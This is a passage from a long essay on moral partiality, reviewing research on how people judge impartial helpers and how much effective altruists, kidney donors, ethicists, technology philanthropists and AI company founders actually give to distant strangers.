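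In studies of social distance, Law, Campbell and Gaesser found that people disapprove of helping a distant person at a closer person's expense and expect such help to damage the helper's relationships. The 2019 preprint of their paper includes a further study in which participants generally approved of helping either a close or a distant person. Participants in both sets of experiments therefore seem to object to passing over someone close, not to generosity to strangers in itself.

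### Friends, spouses and presidents

Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, studied reactions to impartial beneficence, the view that one should promote everyone's good equally. In four studies, 2,086 people read about someone who had to choose between helping one relative and helping a larger number of strangers. In one story, a grandmother who has won $2,000 can give it to a charity that supplies mosquito nets or to her grandson, who needs his car fixed. In another, an engineer can spend the weekend with her lonely mother or rebuild houses for families who lost theirs in a flood.

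About four in five participants in each study thought the money should go to the grandson. Hare's argument for partial habits would not easily justify this gift, since the nets could prevent malaria and the car only needed repairs. Participants were more divided about the weekend, and 55% would have spent it with the mother.

Participants then rated the person who had made the choice or, in the later studies, someone who had given an opinion about it. The table shows the differences as Cohen's d, with positive figures meaning that participants rated the person who favoured the relative higher than the impartial person.

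| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 1.61 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Good friend | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Good spouse | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Good boss | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Good US president | −0.42 | −0.26 | 0.00 | −0.16 |

Participants consistently expected the impartial person to be a worse friend and spouse. Ratings as a boss clearly differed only in the third study, and ratings as president only in the first two.

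In the second and third studies, the impartial person had said that doing more good mattered more than "any duties she has to her grandson", a remark that might have put people off more than the choice itself. Everett and colleagues removed it in the fourth study, and people still saw the impartial person as a worse friend.

Participants in the fourth study also thought the impartial person had more altruistic motives than the partial one (d = 0.76), so they evidently didn't think she was unkind. They probably suspected that if they were her friend and needed help, she might help somebody else instead.

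### Whether the distrust is deserved

Participants in other studies did doubt the impartial person's kindness. Hughes's *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) reports four studies of life-or-death and everyday choices. In the first three, participants rated an impartial person as less moral than a partial one, mainly because they inferred that the impartial person had less capacity for empathy and compassion. In the fourth, they accepted that someone could break an obligation to a loved one with a strong enough justification.

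The popular suspicion that impartial people lack empathy seems to be wrong on average. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) found that people who endorse impartial beneficence tend to have more empathic concern for others. The paper compares the suspicion with Charles Dickens's Mrs Jellyby, who devotes herself to a distant African tribe and neglects her own family. She may be a poor guide to real people who give to strangers.

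Evidence about actual relationships is scarce. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* (2024) found that the people closest to adults who had given a kidney to a stranger did not report worse relationships. This is better evidence than ratings of a fictional grandmother, but the study would miss anyone a donor had driven away, because that person would no longer be the one closest to the donor. Giving a kidney to a stranger also takes less from a family than giving away its savings would.

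Researchers have also tested for distrust in games with real stakes, with conflicting results. In Everett and colleagues' trust game, participants sent about 18.5 of their 30 cents whether the partner had favoured the relative or the strangers, and they expected the impartial partner to return slightly more than the partial one. In a prisoner's dilemma, 72% cooperated with the partial partner and 71% with the impartial one, although 62% would have preferred to play with the partial one.

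However, participants in one of Law and colleagues' studies cooperated less with someone who had helped a distant person at a closer person's expense. *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, which reports three experiments with 1,378 people, also found that participants cooperated less with an impartial person, because they saw that person as less warm, though no less competent. Everett and colleagues suggest that their own games might have missed the effect because the players were strangers to each other, and so had little to fear from someone who treats strangers as well as family.

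Concern for reputation may also affect where people donate. In seven studies, *Does maximizing good make people look bad* compared donors who deliberated about how much good a charity does per dollar with donors who empathized with the recipients. Participants thought the deliberators were less moral and less desirable as social partners. People anticipated this, and when researchers drew their attention to their own reputations, they were more likely to choose causes that aroused empathy but did less good for the money. Some of the donors who passed over a more effective charity abroad may therefore have cared how the choice would look.

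### Why an office-holder should be impartial

McManus and colleagues' fifth study included jobs in which people expect impartiality. Debbie, a professor, receives emails from two students who want advice about graduate school, one a stranger and the other her cousin's daughter, and meets only one of them. Participants thought better of Debbie when she met the stranger (d = 0.28 for moral goodness and 0.33 for trustworthiness), the reverse of their judgment about John. The effect is modest and comes from 196 people in one study.

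Self-interest could explain both standards. Suppose a mayor has 100 council flats to assign and all 10,000 residents of the town want one. In a fair lottery, each resident has a 1% chance. If the mayor first gives flats to 20 relatives and friends, the other 9,980 residents compete for 80 flats, and each has about a 0.8% chance. Almost everybody is worse off, so almost everybody wants an impartial mayor. But residents also gain from their own friends' partiality. A resident can want a friend who would leave work early to drive him to hospital and a mayor who wouldn't house her friends before him, because both would help him.

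This can't be the whole explanation, because McManus's participants had nothing to gain from either John or Debbie. They seem to have been applying rules about who owes what to whom. John's afternoon is his own, so he can spend it on his cousin without taking anything the other tenant had a claim to. But a professor owes attention to all her students, and a mayor hands out flats that belong to the town. Both have taken on duties to people they don't know, which they break by favouring a relative. Such rules may have caught on because most people benefit from them.

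On either explanation, an office-holder owes impartiality only to a particular group. Pavel's argument for a fair lottery gives him no reason to want the mayor to offer flats to people in the next town. Everett and colleagues think people may want leaders who are impartial among their own citizens but partial toward them against outsiders. Their results give this slight support. Participants saw the impartial person as a better president in the two studies that included the flood victims, who lived in the same region, but saw no clear difference in the two that used only a charity for the developing world. However, participants responded similarly to both stories in the earlier studies, so the pattern may be due to chance.

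By contrast, a later study by Everett and a larger group of researchers, reported in 2021, found that people trusted leaders more when the leaders endorsed impartial beneficence. Participants in many countries were shown leaders who took different positions on dilemmas raised by the COVID-19 pandemic, such as whether to reserve scarce medical supplies for the country's own citizens. So some people want impartiality from leaders even across borders. But participants were only judging a leader's principle, which is easier than giving something up themselves. The Germans who compared vaccine agreements preferred those that vaccinated more Germans.

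### The order of love

The dispute reached American politics in January 2025, when Vice President J. D. Vance, a Catholic, used a television interview to defend putting Americans first. He cited what he called an old Christian idea, that a person's "compassion belongs first" to their family and fellow citizens and only then to the rest of the world, according to The Catholic Telegraph's *Pope Francis, Vance clash over 'ordo amoris'*. He later identified the idea as the *ordo amoris*, Latin for the order of love. James Martin, a Jesuit priest, objected that for Jesus everyone is your neighbour, as Axios' *Pope jabs Vance, criticizes Trump admin for mass deportations* (2025) reports.

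Pope Francis responded in a February letter to the American bishops about the government's mass deportation programme. He did not name Vance, but wrote that "Christian love is not a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people. He asked Christians to find the true order of love in the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured man from a rival people after two of the man's compatriots have walked past. The injured man is socially distant from the Samaritan but physically close, much like the drowning child in the pond.

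Commonweal's *Pope Francis renounces J.D. Vance on Immigrants* (2025) traces the phrase to Augustine's *City of God* and Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*. Aquinas thought that people should generally love those closest to them more, but should help a stranger in extreme need before their own father if his need is less urgent. Augustine wrote in *On Christian Doctrine* that we should love everyone equally but, since we can't help everyone, should look after those whom circumstances have brought closest to us, as if by lot. Augustine's view is nearer to Hare's than to Scheffler's, because closeness determines who helps whom without making anyone matter more.

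Vance's ranking alone does little to determine how much weight foreigners get, since a voter can put compatriots first and still weigh foreigners almost as much. Taken literally, "after that" could also mean that foreigners get nothing until every American has enough, which would make foreigners' weight almost zero in practice. Francis didn't claim that parents owe every child what they owe their own. He accepted that a nation may defend itself against violent criminals and regulate migration, as long as this doesn't come about through "the privilege of some and the sacrifice of others".

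Their sharpest disagreement was therefore about deportation, where the order of love is least useful. John may leave his new neighbour to carry her own furniture, but he may not throw it back into the street. Similarly, a ranking of whom to help first may give a government reason to house its own citizens before newcomers. It doesn't settle whether the government may remove a family that already lives in the country, because that is a question about harming people.

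## How impartial committed altruists are in practice

Some people reject the order of love and say that a stranger matters as much as a brother. Many of them belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Others have never joined a movement but have given a kidney to a stranger. The choices of both groups are the best evidence of how much partiality remains in people who think they shouldn't have it, or who seem to have unusually little.

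### Impartial beneficence on a questionnaire

Kahane and colleagues built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which they present in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, to measure how strongly people endorse impartial beneficence. Respondents rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five of them concern impartial beneficence:

- People should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour those close to them.
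- If you can save a life in an emergency only by sacrificing your own leg, you must do so.
- We should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed.
- It is wrong to keep money you don't really need if effective causes could use it.
- Failing to help someone is just as wrong as harming them.

Only the statement about caring equally mentions people close to us. Three of the others are about giving up something of one's own. Suppose Olga puts her children first, so she strongly disagrees with the statement about caring equally but strongly agrees with the rest. She still scores 5.8 out of 7. A high score is therefore better evidence of a demanding morality than of an impartial one.

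The scale's other four statements measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt innocent people for the greater good. One is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. Utilitarians, who think we should always do whatever produces the most welfare overall, accept both ideas in principle. For years, psychologists studied utilitarian thinking by asking only about harm, for example whether it would be right to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

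Someone might push a man to his death to save five people because they care so much about the five, or because hurting him doesn't bother them. Kahane and colleagues tested these two explanations in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015). Participants who approved of such sacrifices were no more inclined than others to give to people in poor countries, reject favouritism toward compatriots or identify with all humanity, and on some measures they were less inclined. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane adds that people's answers depend heavily on whether the person they would sacrifice is a foreigner or a compatriot, a stranger or a relative.

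Among 282 Americans recruited online, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were only weakly correlated (0.14). Among 81 moral philosophers, most of them graduate students, the correlation was 0.75, probably because philosophers try to make their views consistent with a theory. Kidney donors resemble the general public in separating the two. According to Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, donors endorsed impartial beneficence but not instrumental harm.

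Only a minority of people strongly support impartial beneficence. In two American samples, people averaged about 3.7 on those five statements, slightly below the neutral point of 4, and 16% averaged 5 or more.

### What effective altruists give

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities until they retire. Most people who identify with effective altruism give much less. Rethink Priorities surveys the movement regularly, and its 2020 survey was the last to ask how much people donate. Its report *Donations* found that the median respondent gave 2.14% of their income in 2019, and about a fifth gave 10% or more. Among respondents who worked full-time and earned over $10,000, the median was 2.92% and about 24% gave at least 10%.

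A few people give most of the money. The average share of income donated was 9.4%, more than four times the median. In the previous survey, Rethink Priorities found that 1.3% of donors had given 57% of the total for 2018. Some respondents were "earning to give", or choosing a well-paid job in order to donate more. Even in this group, the median gift in the 2020 survey was under 5% of income, though it was around 20% among those in the group who had joined the movement by 2014.

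The typical effective altruist still gave about three times as large a share of income as a typical person in the UK. Kahane and colleagues put the median UK donation at £168 a year and the median salary at about £27,000, so a typical person gave roughly 0.6%. The figures for the two groups come from different years and different kinds of survey, however. Effective altruists also chose whether to answer the movement's survey and reported their own donations, so their true median may be lower.

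There is little evidence on how many people keep their pledges. The closest comes from the *EA Survey 2017 Series*, which followed 184 people across three surveys and found that their donations rose every year. But people who stop giving may also stop answering the surveys, and the 184 included donors who had not pledged.

Effective altruists' choice of causes is a better sign of their impartiality than the amounts they give. Of those who named the charities they gave to in 2018, 39% had supported charities for the global poor, while about 5% of all American donations go to international affairs. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave the highest priority to global health and poverty and to the risks of advanced AI, and a quarter were vegan. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global poverty dominated the early surveys.

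Giving to some of these causes doesn't test partiality, because research to prevent pandemics or AI disasters also protects the donor's own children. A gift to a malaria charity is a clearer test, but it doesn't prove that the donor is impartial. If a dollar does ten times as much good abroad, as in Karim's example, a donor who sends every penny there may be completely impartial, or may value a foreigner only a fifth as much as a neighbour and still prefer to give abroad.

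### What they keep

Most effective altruists who give away a tenth of their income spend the rest on themselves and their families, or save it. Suppose Rosa lives alone on $60,000 a year and gives to people who live on $1,000. If every dollar reaches them and she gives the amount she thinks best, her altruism weight on them is the welfare she loses by giving the last dollar divided by the welfare they gain from it. If welfare is logarithmic in income, that weight is $1,000 divided by the amount she keeps.

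| Share of income Rosa gives | What she keeps | Implied weight (γ = 1) | Implied weight (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $58,800 | 0.017 | 0.13 |
| 10% | $54,000 | 0.019 | 0.14 |
| 50% | $30,000 | 0.033 | 0.18 |
| 90% | $6,000 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Giving five times as much hardly changes the implied weight, for the same reason that doubling an aid budget doesn't. Rosa's income is so far above the recipients' that only an extreme sacrifice would bring their incomes close. These weights also compare strangers with Rosa herself, so they combine selfishness with partiality. She could care about strangers as much as she cares about her friends and still have a weight of 0.02.

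The table is too harsh on Rosa in one respect, because if she lived on $6,000 she might lose her job and have nothing to give. People in the movement argue more broadly that someone who lives decently can keep giving for forty years, while someone who gives everything may burn out after two. Singer applies similar reasoning to public standards in *The Life You Can Save* (2009), where he asks most comfortable people for only about 5% of their income because a lower standard raises more money by getting more people to give.

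Both arguments justify comfort by its effects on strangers, much as Hare justified a mother's love by its effects on children in general. They could justify Rosa's rent and holidays, but not everything she buys. For example, if she would work just as hard without a better sofa, she is buying it for her own sake.

Julia Wise, who works in the movement and has given away around half of her household's income for many years, defends such spending differently. In "You have more than one goal, and that's fine" (2019), she argues that people have goals besides improving the world, and that cost-effectiveness is the wrong test for those. Someone who gives $50 to a friend's fundraiser may simply want to support the friend, and needn't pretend that it is the best use of $50. On this view, a person can spend one budget impartially on doing good and keep another for their own life.

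This removes the conflict within each budget, but somebody still has to decide how large each budget should be. If Rosa moves $1,000 from the budget for strangers to the one for her sister, she has favoured her sister, however impartially she spends the rest.

### People who give a kidney to a stranger

In 2017, 258 Americans gave a kidney without naming a recipient, about one person in 1.3 million. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study of vegetarian children, cites an estimate of about 4,000 such donations in the United States from 2001 to 2022, or one for every 80,000 people. More people would presumably be willing, since hospitals accept only healthy volunteers and many people don't know they can donate this way.

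The psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues at Georgetown University have studied these donors for years. Their early comparison of social discounting, the fall in generosity as people become socially more distant, involved only 21 donors and 39 other people, according to Georgetown University. In a larger study, Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, gave the usual test to 217 people from six groups of unusual altruists and 58 comparison participants. They estimated each group's discount rate, which is the k in the hyperbola. Here it is as a fraction of the comparison group's rate:

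| Group | Discount rate relative to comparison group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liver donors | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.68 |
| Kidney donors to strangers | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.65 |
| Humanitarian aid workers | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.80 |
| Kidney donors to a person they named | 0.38 | 0.16 to 0.90 |
| Heroic rescuers | 0.49 | 0.11 to 2.1 |
| Bone marrow donors | 0.53 | 0.20 to 1.4 |

The intervals are wide because the groups are small, and the results for rescuers and marrow donors could be due to chance. But generosity clearly fell more slowly with distance among people who had given a kidney to a stranger. Based on their fitted curve, they would give up very roughly 0.3 to 0.6 times as much for person 100 on their list as for person 1, compared with 0.1 to 0.25 times as much for ordinary participants. The ranges reflect differences by sex and uncertainty about how the model treats age.

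Even the donors give up less for people who are more distant from them, and the test may understate their partiality. Participants would give up about $85 for the closest person, which is roughly the most this kind of test can record. A donor who would give up $200 for her son would get the same result as one who would give up $85.

In the usual test, participants weigh their own money against someone else's, so the test measures selfishness as well as partiality. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Marsh and colleagues instead had 59 donors and 71 other people divide money between two others. A participant might choose between $145 for their closest friend or relative and $75 each for that person and someone less close. Splitting the money gives the closer person $70 less and the other person $75 more, so it makes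 sense only for a participant who gives the more distant person at least 0.93 times as much weight as the closer one. At the end, the researchers picked one decision at random and paid out a tenth of the amount.

Donors split the money more often than the comparison group in 26 of the 28 pairings of closer and more distant people. The donors were richer, which might explain part of the difference, but the main result held after the researchers accounted for income, age and gender. The donors' closest friends and relatives were also less inclined than other people's friends and relatives to favour themselves over distant recipients. Donors may choose partners who share their values, influence their partners' values, or do both.

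Kidney donors do not stand out on every measure. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, they scored no higher than other people on self-reported empathy or on a common test of how people prefer to divide money, though that test has no option that represents an outright sacrifice. All these studies tested donors after they had donated, so giving away a kidney could have made some of them more impartial. Donors usually insist, though, that they are nothing special and did what anyone would have done.

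### Ethics professors

Some professional philosophers have spent decades on arguments like Singer's, so they are a natural group to study for the effects of moral reflection. In "The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors" (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. They asked all three groups about topics such as voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat and giving to charity, and checked some of the answers against records or the professors' behavior.

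The ethicists often had stricter opinions. Sixty per cent of them thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. But more than a third of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not clearly different from the other groups. They also thought professors should give more to charity, but did not report clearly larger gifts than professors outside philosophy. They were no more reliable in answering students' emails.

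Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found much the same, with one exception. Ethicists, who condemned eating meat more often, also said they ate less of it.

Schwitzgebel suspects that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, rather than to live up to their own principles. That would explain why an argument can change an ethicist's opinion about eating meat without changing what she eats. It might also explain some of effective altruists' giving, if newcomers go by what other members give rather than by the pledge.

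These studies provide little evidence about partiality as such, because many ethicists defend being partial. In Kahane and colleagues' sample of moral philosophers, only about a quarter described themselves as utilitarians of any kind, even though the researchers deliberately recruited from some institutes with utilitarian leanings. An ethicist who pays for her son's piano lessons and gives nothing to Oxfam may be doing what she believes is right.

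### How much is weakness of will

Nobody seems to have found a group of people who weigh everyone equally in practice. In choices about small sums, people who give a kidney to a stranger come closest. They would give up perhaps 0.3 to 0.6 times as much of their own money for a near stranger as for the person closest to them. If Rosa is a fair model, even effective altruists who give away half their income weigh a poor foreigner at a few hundredths of themselves when welfare is logarithmic, and at less than a fifth with γ = 0.5. These figures aren't directly comparable with the kidney donors', because they compare a poor foreigner with Rosa herself, and her whole way of life is at stake.

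Weakness of will explains the part of this gap that people themselves see as a failure. Suppose Rosa gives 2% of her income and believes she ought to give 10%, but treating everybody equally would mean giving 80%, the most she could spare without losing her job. Weakness of will explains 8 of the 78 missing percentage points, or about a tenth. She doesn't think she owes the other 70. Stefan also gives 2%, but as a strict utilitarian he believes he ought to give 80%, so weakness of will explains his entire gap.

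Most effective altruists probably fall between the two but nearer to Rosa, since the movement asks members to give 10% of their income and some openly defend spending the rest on themselves and their families. That would put the share due to weak will between a tenth and a half. This is a guess, and it would be too low if many who recommend 10% in public privately think they owe far more. Kahane and colleagues note that even avowed utilitarians admit they fall short of their ideal.

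Among kidney donors, neither willpower nor explicit moral belief seems to explain much of their impartiality. How evenly the 59 donors split money between other people was closely related to how generous they were with their own, but not to their scores on impartial beneficence or two other morality questionnaires. Since donors as a group endorse impartial beneficence, their scores may have varied too little to predict anything. But the donors also weren't unusually conscientious, as people who act by force of will might be. Rhoads and colleagues conclude that donors simply value other people's welfare more.

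Brain scans support this. *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* (Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023) found that activity in regions involved in social decisions tracked how much the donors valued the welfare of others. The study also tested a meditation course meant to make people kinder. Participants who took it became no more generous but found the choices harder.

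## What technology donors and AI developers give, and to whom

Most kidney donors and effective altruists do not build AI. An AI that followed only its developers' extrapolated volition would start from the developers' own concern for others. The evidence about that concern is mostly indirect. It consists of a survey of technology founders' politics, records of where rich people in the industry send their money, and promises some AI developers have made about their shares.

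### The politics of technology founders

For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, in February 2017. They approached 4,245 people, of whom 691 answered, and kept the 603 who were American citizens or residents, most of them millionaires. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

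A globalism score from 0 to 1 combined answers to four questions: whether the United States should pay less attention to problems overseas, whether trade agreements should put American jobs ahead of foreign ones, how much immigration to allow, and whether free trade agreements are a good thing. Founders scored 0.14 to 0.36 points higher than the general public, Democrats, Republicans and Republican donors, but not higher than Democratic donors. 87% of founders supported free trade agreements, and 56% wanted more immigration, 15 percentage points more than Democrats in the general public.

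Broockman and colleagues had predicted this because they expected founders to put a comparatively high weight on the welfare of non-Americans. But, as they acknowledge, free trade and immigration also help technology companies sell abroad and hire engineers. The question about problems overseas is a better test because founders have less to gain from either answer. On that question, 53% of founders disagreed that the country should pay less attention to those problems.

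The study's separate measure of cosmopolitanism is less useful. It includes whether people consider themselves citizens of the world, but also whether they have a passport, have been to Europe and have eaten sushi. Rich people are likely to score highly on it however much they care about foreigners.

Technology founders were about as willing as Democrats to tax the rich and spend more on poor Americans, so their globalism doesn't seem to come at the expense of their compatriots. They differed from Democrats mainly in opposing regulation.

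Broockman and colleagues also surveyed computer science students at Stanford, some of whom would later join the industry. These students were more globalist than college-educated Democrats, which suggests that people in the industry hold this outlook before they become wealthy. But biology students at Stanford were too, so the outlook may have more to do with the university than with computing. The survey is nearly ten years old, and several well-known founders have since become allies of Donald Trump.

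### Where Silicon Valley's money goes

In 2016 the consulting firm Open Impact published *The Giving Code*, a report on philanthropy in the two counties at the centre of Silicon Valley. Inside Philanthropy's *Silicon Valley Fortunes Grow, but Frustrating Trends in the Region’s Philanthropy Persist* reports that households there that itemized their tax deductions gave 3.7% of their assets, against 2.17% nationally. But little of the money that passed through institutions stayed nearby. The first three rows below come from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Silicon Valley Donors Ignore Local Needs, Report Finds* (2016), and the last from San José Spotlight's *Silicon Valley’s wealthiest skip their own backyard* (2025). A donor-advised fund holds money a donor has already given away until the donor recommends a charity for it.

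| Source of the gifts | Total | Share that stayed in the two counties |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundations, 2013 | $1.2 billion | about 7% |
| Local donors' advised funds at two national providers | $432 million | 21% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation, 2015 | $480 million | about 16% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation, in the 2025 report | $1.52 billion | 8.6% |

Technology donors look unusually free of home bias compared with New Zealanders from the South Island, who nearly always chose a South Island charity. But much of the money that leaves Silicon Valley stays in the United States. According to *The Giving Code*, people who are new to giving often start with universities, hospitals, their children's private schools and well-known national charities.

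*International Giving by U.S. Community Foundations* reports that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation awarded $98 million to international programmes in 2014. If the foundation paid out about as much that year as in 2015, roughly a fifth of its grant money went to such programmes, compared with about 5% of all American donations. The foundation's donors therefore probably gave a much larger share abroad than other Americans did, but still gave about four fifths at home.

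A gift abroad can still be partial. The community foundation's chief executive, Nicole Taylor, told San José Spotlight that many people in the valley moved there from elsewhere and want to give to "their home country, or their home state or home city". If an engineer from Hyderabad pays for a school there, his gift counts towards the international total even though it favours his own community.

Donors can give little to their neighbours without treating everyone equally. Kathy Kwan, a philanthropist who makes a point of giving locally, says in San Jose Inside's *Silicon Valley Philanthropists Often Overlook Local Needs, According to New Report* that she nearly walked out of an AIDS clinic because its patients' suffering was so hard to see. She thinks people find it uncomfortable to admit there are such problems close to home. Donors who avoid poor neighbours because of this discomfort may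 care no more about poor people abroad than about those nearby.

Emmett Carson, who ran the community foundation in 2016, objected that the report defined the local area too narrowly, since most of his foundation's grants went to the wider Bay Area. But in figures reported in 2025, 79% of the money went outside the region.

### The largest technology donors

Each year, The Chronicle of Philanthropy ranks the 50 Americans who give the most. *Philanthropy 50* (Di Mento, 2026) lists $22.4 billion in gifts and pledges for 2025. Twelve of the donors or couples made their money in technology, and they account for about $10.6 billion of that. The table sorts them by the main cause Di Mento gives for each. For Gates and Allen, it uses the descriptions in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy 50 2026* (2026).

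| Main cause | Technology donors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Global health and development, with some education | Bill Gates | $3.7 billion |
| Science and medical research | Paul Allen, the Quilter family | $3.15 billion |
| Health care, universities and student aid | Marc and Lynne Benioff, Brad and Alys Smith, Daniel Riccio | $0.29 billion |
| Various | the Dells, the Schmidts, Chan and Zuckerberg, the Duffields, Sergey Brin, the Omidyars | $3.45 billion |

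About a third of the money went to a mixture of causes, so the list can't show how much of it helped people abroad. Apart from Gates, no technology donor in the table has the global poor as a main cause. Jacklyn and Miguel Bezos, the parents of Amazon's founder, pledged up to $500 million to UNICEF, but Di Mento classes their money as family wealth. Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle (2026) noted in *Bill Gates was a top 3 philanthropist last year* that no other donors in the ranking clearly gave foreign aid as high a priority as Gates did, though some of their foundations support it.

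Gates gave to his own foundation, which does much of its work on disease and poverty in poor countries. Michael and Susan Dell, by contrast, promised $6.25 billion late in 2025 to put $250 into an investment account for each of about 25 million American children. According to OPB's *Phil and Penny Knight’s donation to OHSU* (2025), the Dells' money will go through the US Treasury, and the Chronicle left the gift off its list of the year's biggest because it was not clear that a charity would receive the money.

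If the Dells' gift is comparable to the earlier gift to a compatriot on $40,000 instead of a foreigner on $1,000, it implies that they give a foreigner at most 0.025 times the weight they give a compatriot. But the Dells may never have compared the two uses. They may also hope that the accounts will teach families to save or prompt other donors to add to them, which the calculation leaves out.

Gifts to science are even harder to interpret, because a new treatment can help both strangers around the world and the donor's own family. Brin gave $50 million to the Michael J. Fox Foundation for research on Parkinson's disease. His mother had Parkinson's, and he carries a gene that raises his own risk. The research may greatly help strangers, but someone who cared only about himself and his family might have funded it too.

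The ranking also omits some of the largest donors. MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon, says she gave $7.1 billion in 2025, which would have put her first. The Chronicle leaves her out because she doesn't provide enough information about her giving. ThinkAdvisor's *12 Biggest US Mega Donors to Charity in 2025* (2026) says several other major donors are missing because they gave through their foundations. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money funds much of effective altruism, isn't on the list, perhaps for this reason. Only 19 of the 50 donors are among the 400 richest Americans, so the ranking covers rich people who give a lot rather than rich people in general.

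### Promises, transfers and spending

Charitable money can take years to reach the charity that spends it. A donor may first promise the money, then transfer it to a foundation or donor-advised fund, which later pays it to the charity. American foundations have to pay out only about 5% of their assets each year. In 2015, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth $45 billion, during their lifetimes. The ranking credits them with $608 million for 2025, but it counts only gifts to charities and foundations, and they also work through a company.

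Most of the money associated with AI developers has been pledged but not yet given away. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that he and the company's six other co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that Forbes then put each co-founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion in total. When Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the pledges were worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The increase came from a higher stock price rather than a larger pledged share, and the price could fall before the co-founders give the money away.

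Employees have pledged shares too. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that these were worth billions of dollars and that the company was matching them. The match was reportedly three for one in the early years, on up to half of an employee's shares, and one for one on up to a quarter for people who joined from 2025. With a three-for-one match, an employee who gives up a dollar sends four to charity, so someone might give even if they weigh strangers only a quarter as much as an unmatched gift would require. Most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

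OpenAI's rules limited what its employees could give. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reports that the company let current and former staff donate vested shares in November 2025, for the first time since 2022. Comparing what staff at the two companies had donated by then would have reflected their employers' policies as well as their generosity.

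OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, announced in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to protecting society against risks from AI. This is an organization's decision, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers care about. How much the money helps foreigners will depend partly on whether poor countries can afford any treatments that result.

More money has reached charities from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main funder is Moskovitz. It has allocated over $8 billion since 2014 to causes such as global health, animal welfare and AI safety, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Đợt IPO kỷ lục của Anthropic làm dấy lên kỳ vọng*. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* implies a total of about $4 billion since Coefficient Giving began, so the two outlets may be counting different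 things, such as grants promised and grants paid. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money mostly to health charities in poor countries, to $1 billion.

| Money | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' shares | $112 billion at the IPO price | Promised |
| Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund | 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at the IPO price | Planned |
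| OpenAI Foundation's initial commitment | $25 billion | Promised |
| Bill Gates's gift in 2025 | $3.7 billion | Transferred to his foundation |
| Coefficient Giving's grants since 2014 | over $8 billion | Allocated to charities, with some perhaps unpaid |

Anthropic has chosen recipients for some smaller sums. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that the company will spend $150 million placing 1,000 people in nonprofits around the United States to help them use AI, and $200 million on support for workers displaced by AI, beginning with research. The first programme helps Americans, and it may also win Anthropic customers, since the nonprofits receive free credits to use its model. Companies often give to causes related to their business, so these programmes are weak evidence of how Anthropic's staff would give their own money.

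### What an 80% pledge implies

A pledge of 80% sounds far more altruistic than the 10% that Giving What We Can asks for. Calculating a co-founder's altruism weight in the same way as Rosa's, however, gives a strange result. At the IPO price, each co-founder would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. If the $4 billion pays for spending of 4% a year, that is $160 million a year. For someone who gives to people living on $1,000 and thinks 80% is the best amount, the weight on a recipient is:

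1,000 / 160,000,000 ≈ 0.000006

Rosa gave 10% of her $60,000 salary and had a weight of about 0.019, some 3,000 times the co-founders' weight. This doesn't mean they care 3,000 times less than she does, since they may plan to give more later, or keep shares so that they can influence the company. A very rich person can give away most of a fortune while caring very little about strangers, because the last few billion dollars add almost nothing to the donor's own life. The pledge is strong evidence that the co-founders are generous compared with other billionaires, most of whom could easily afford to do the same, but it doesn't show whether they weigh a stranger at a thousandth of themselves or as an equal.

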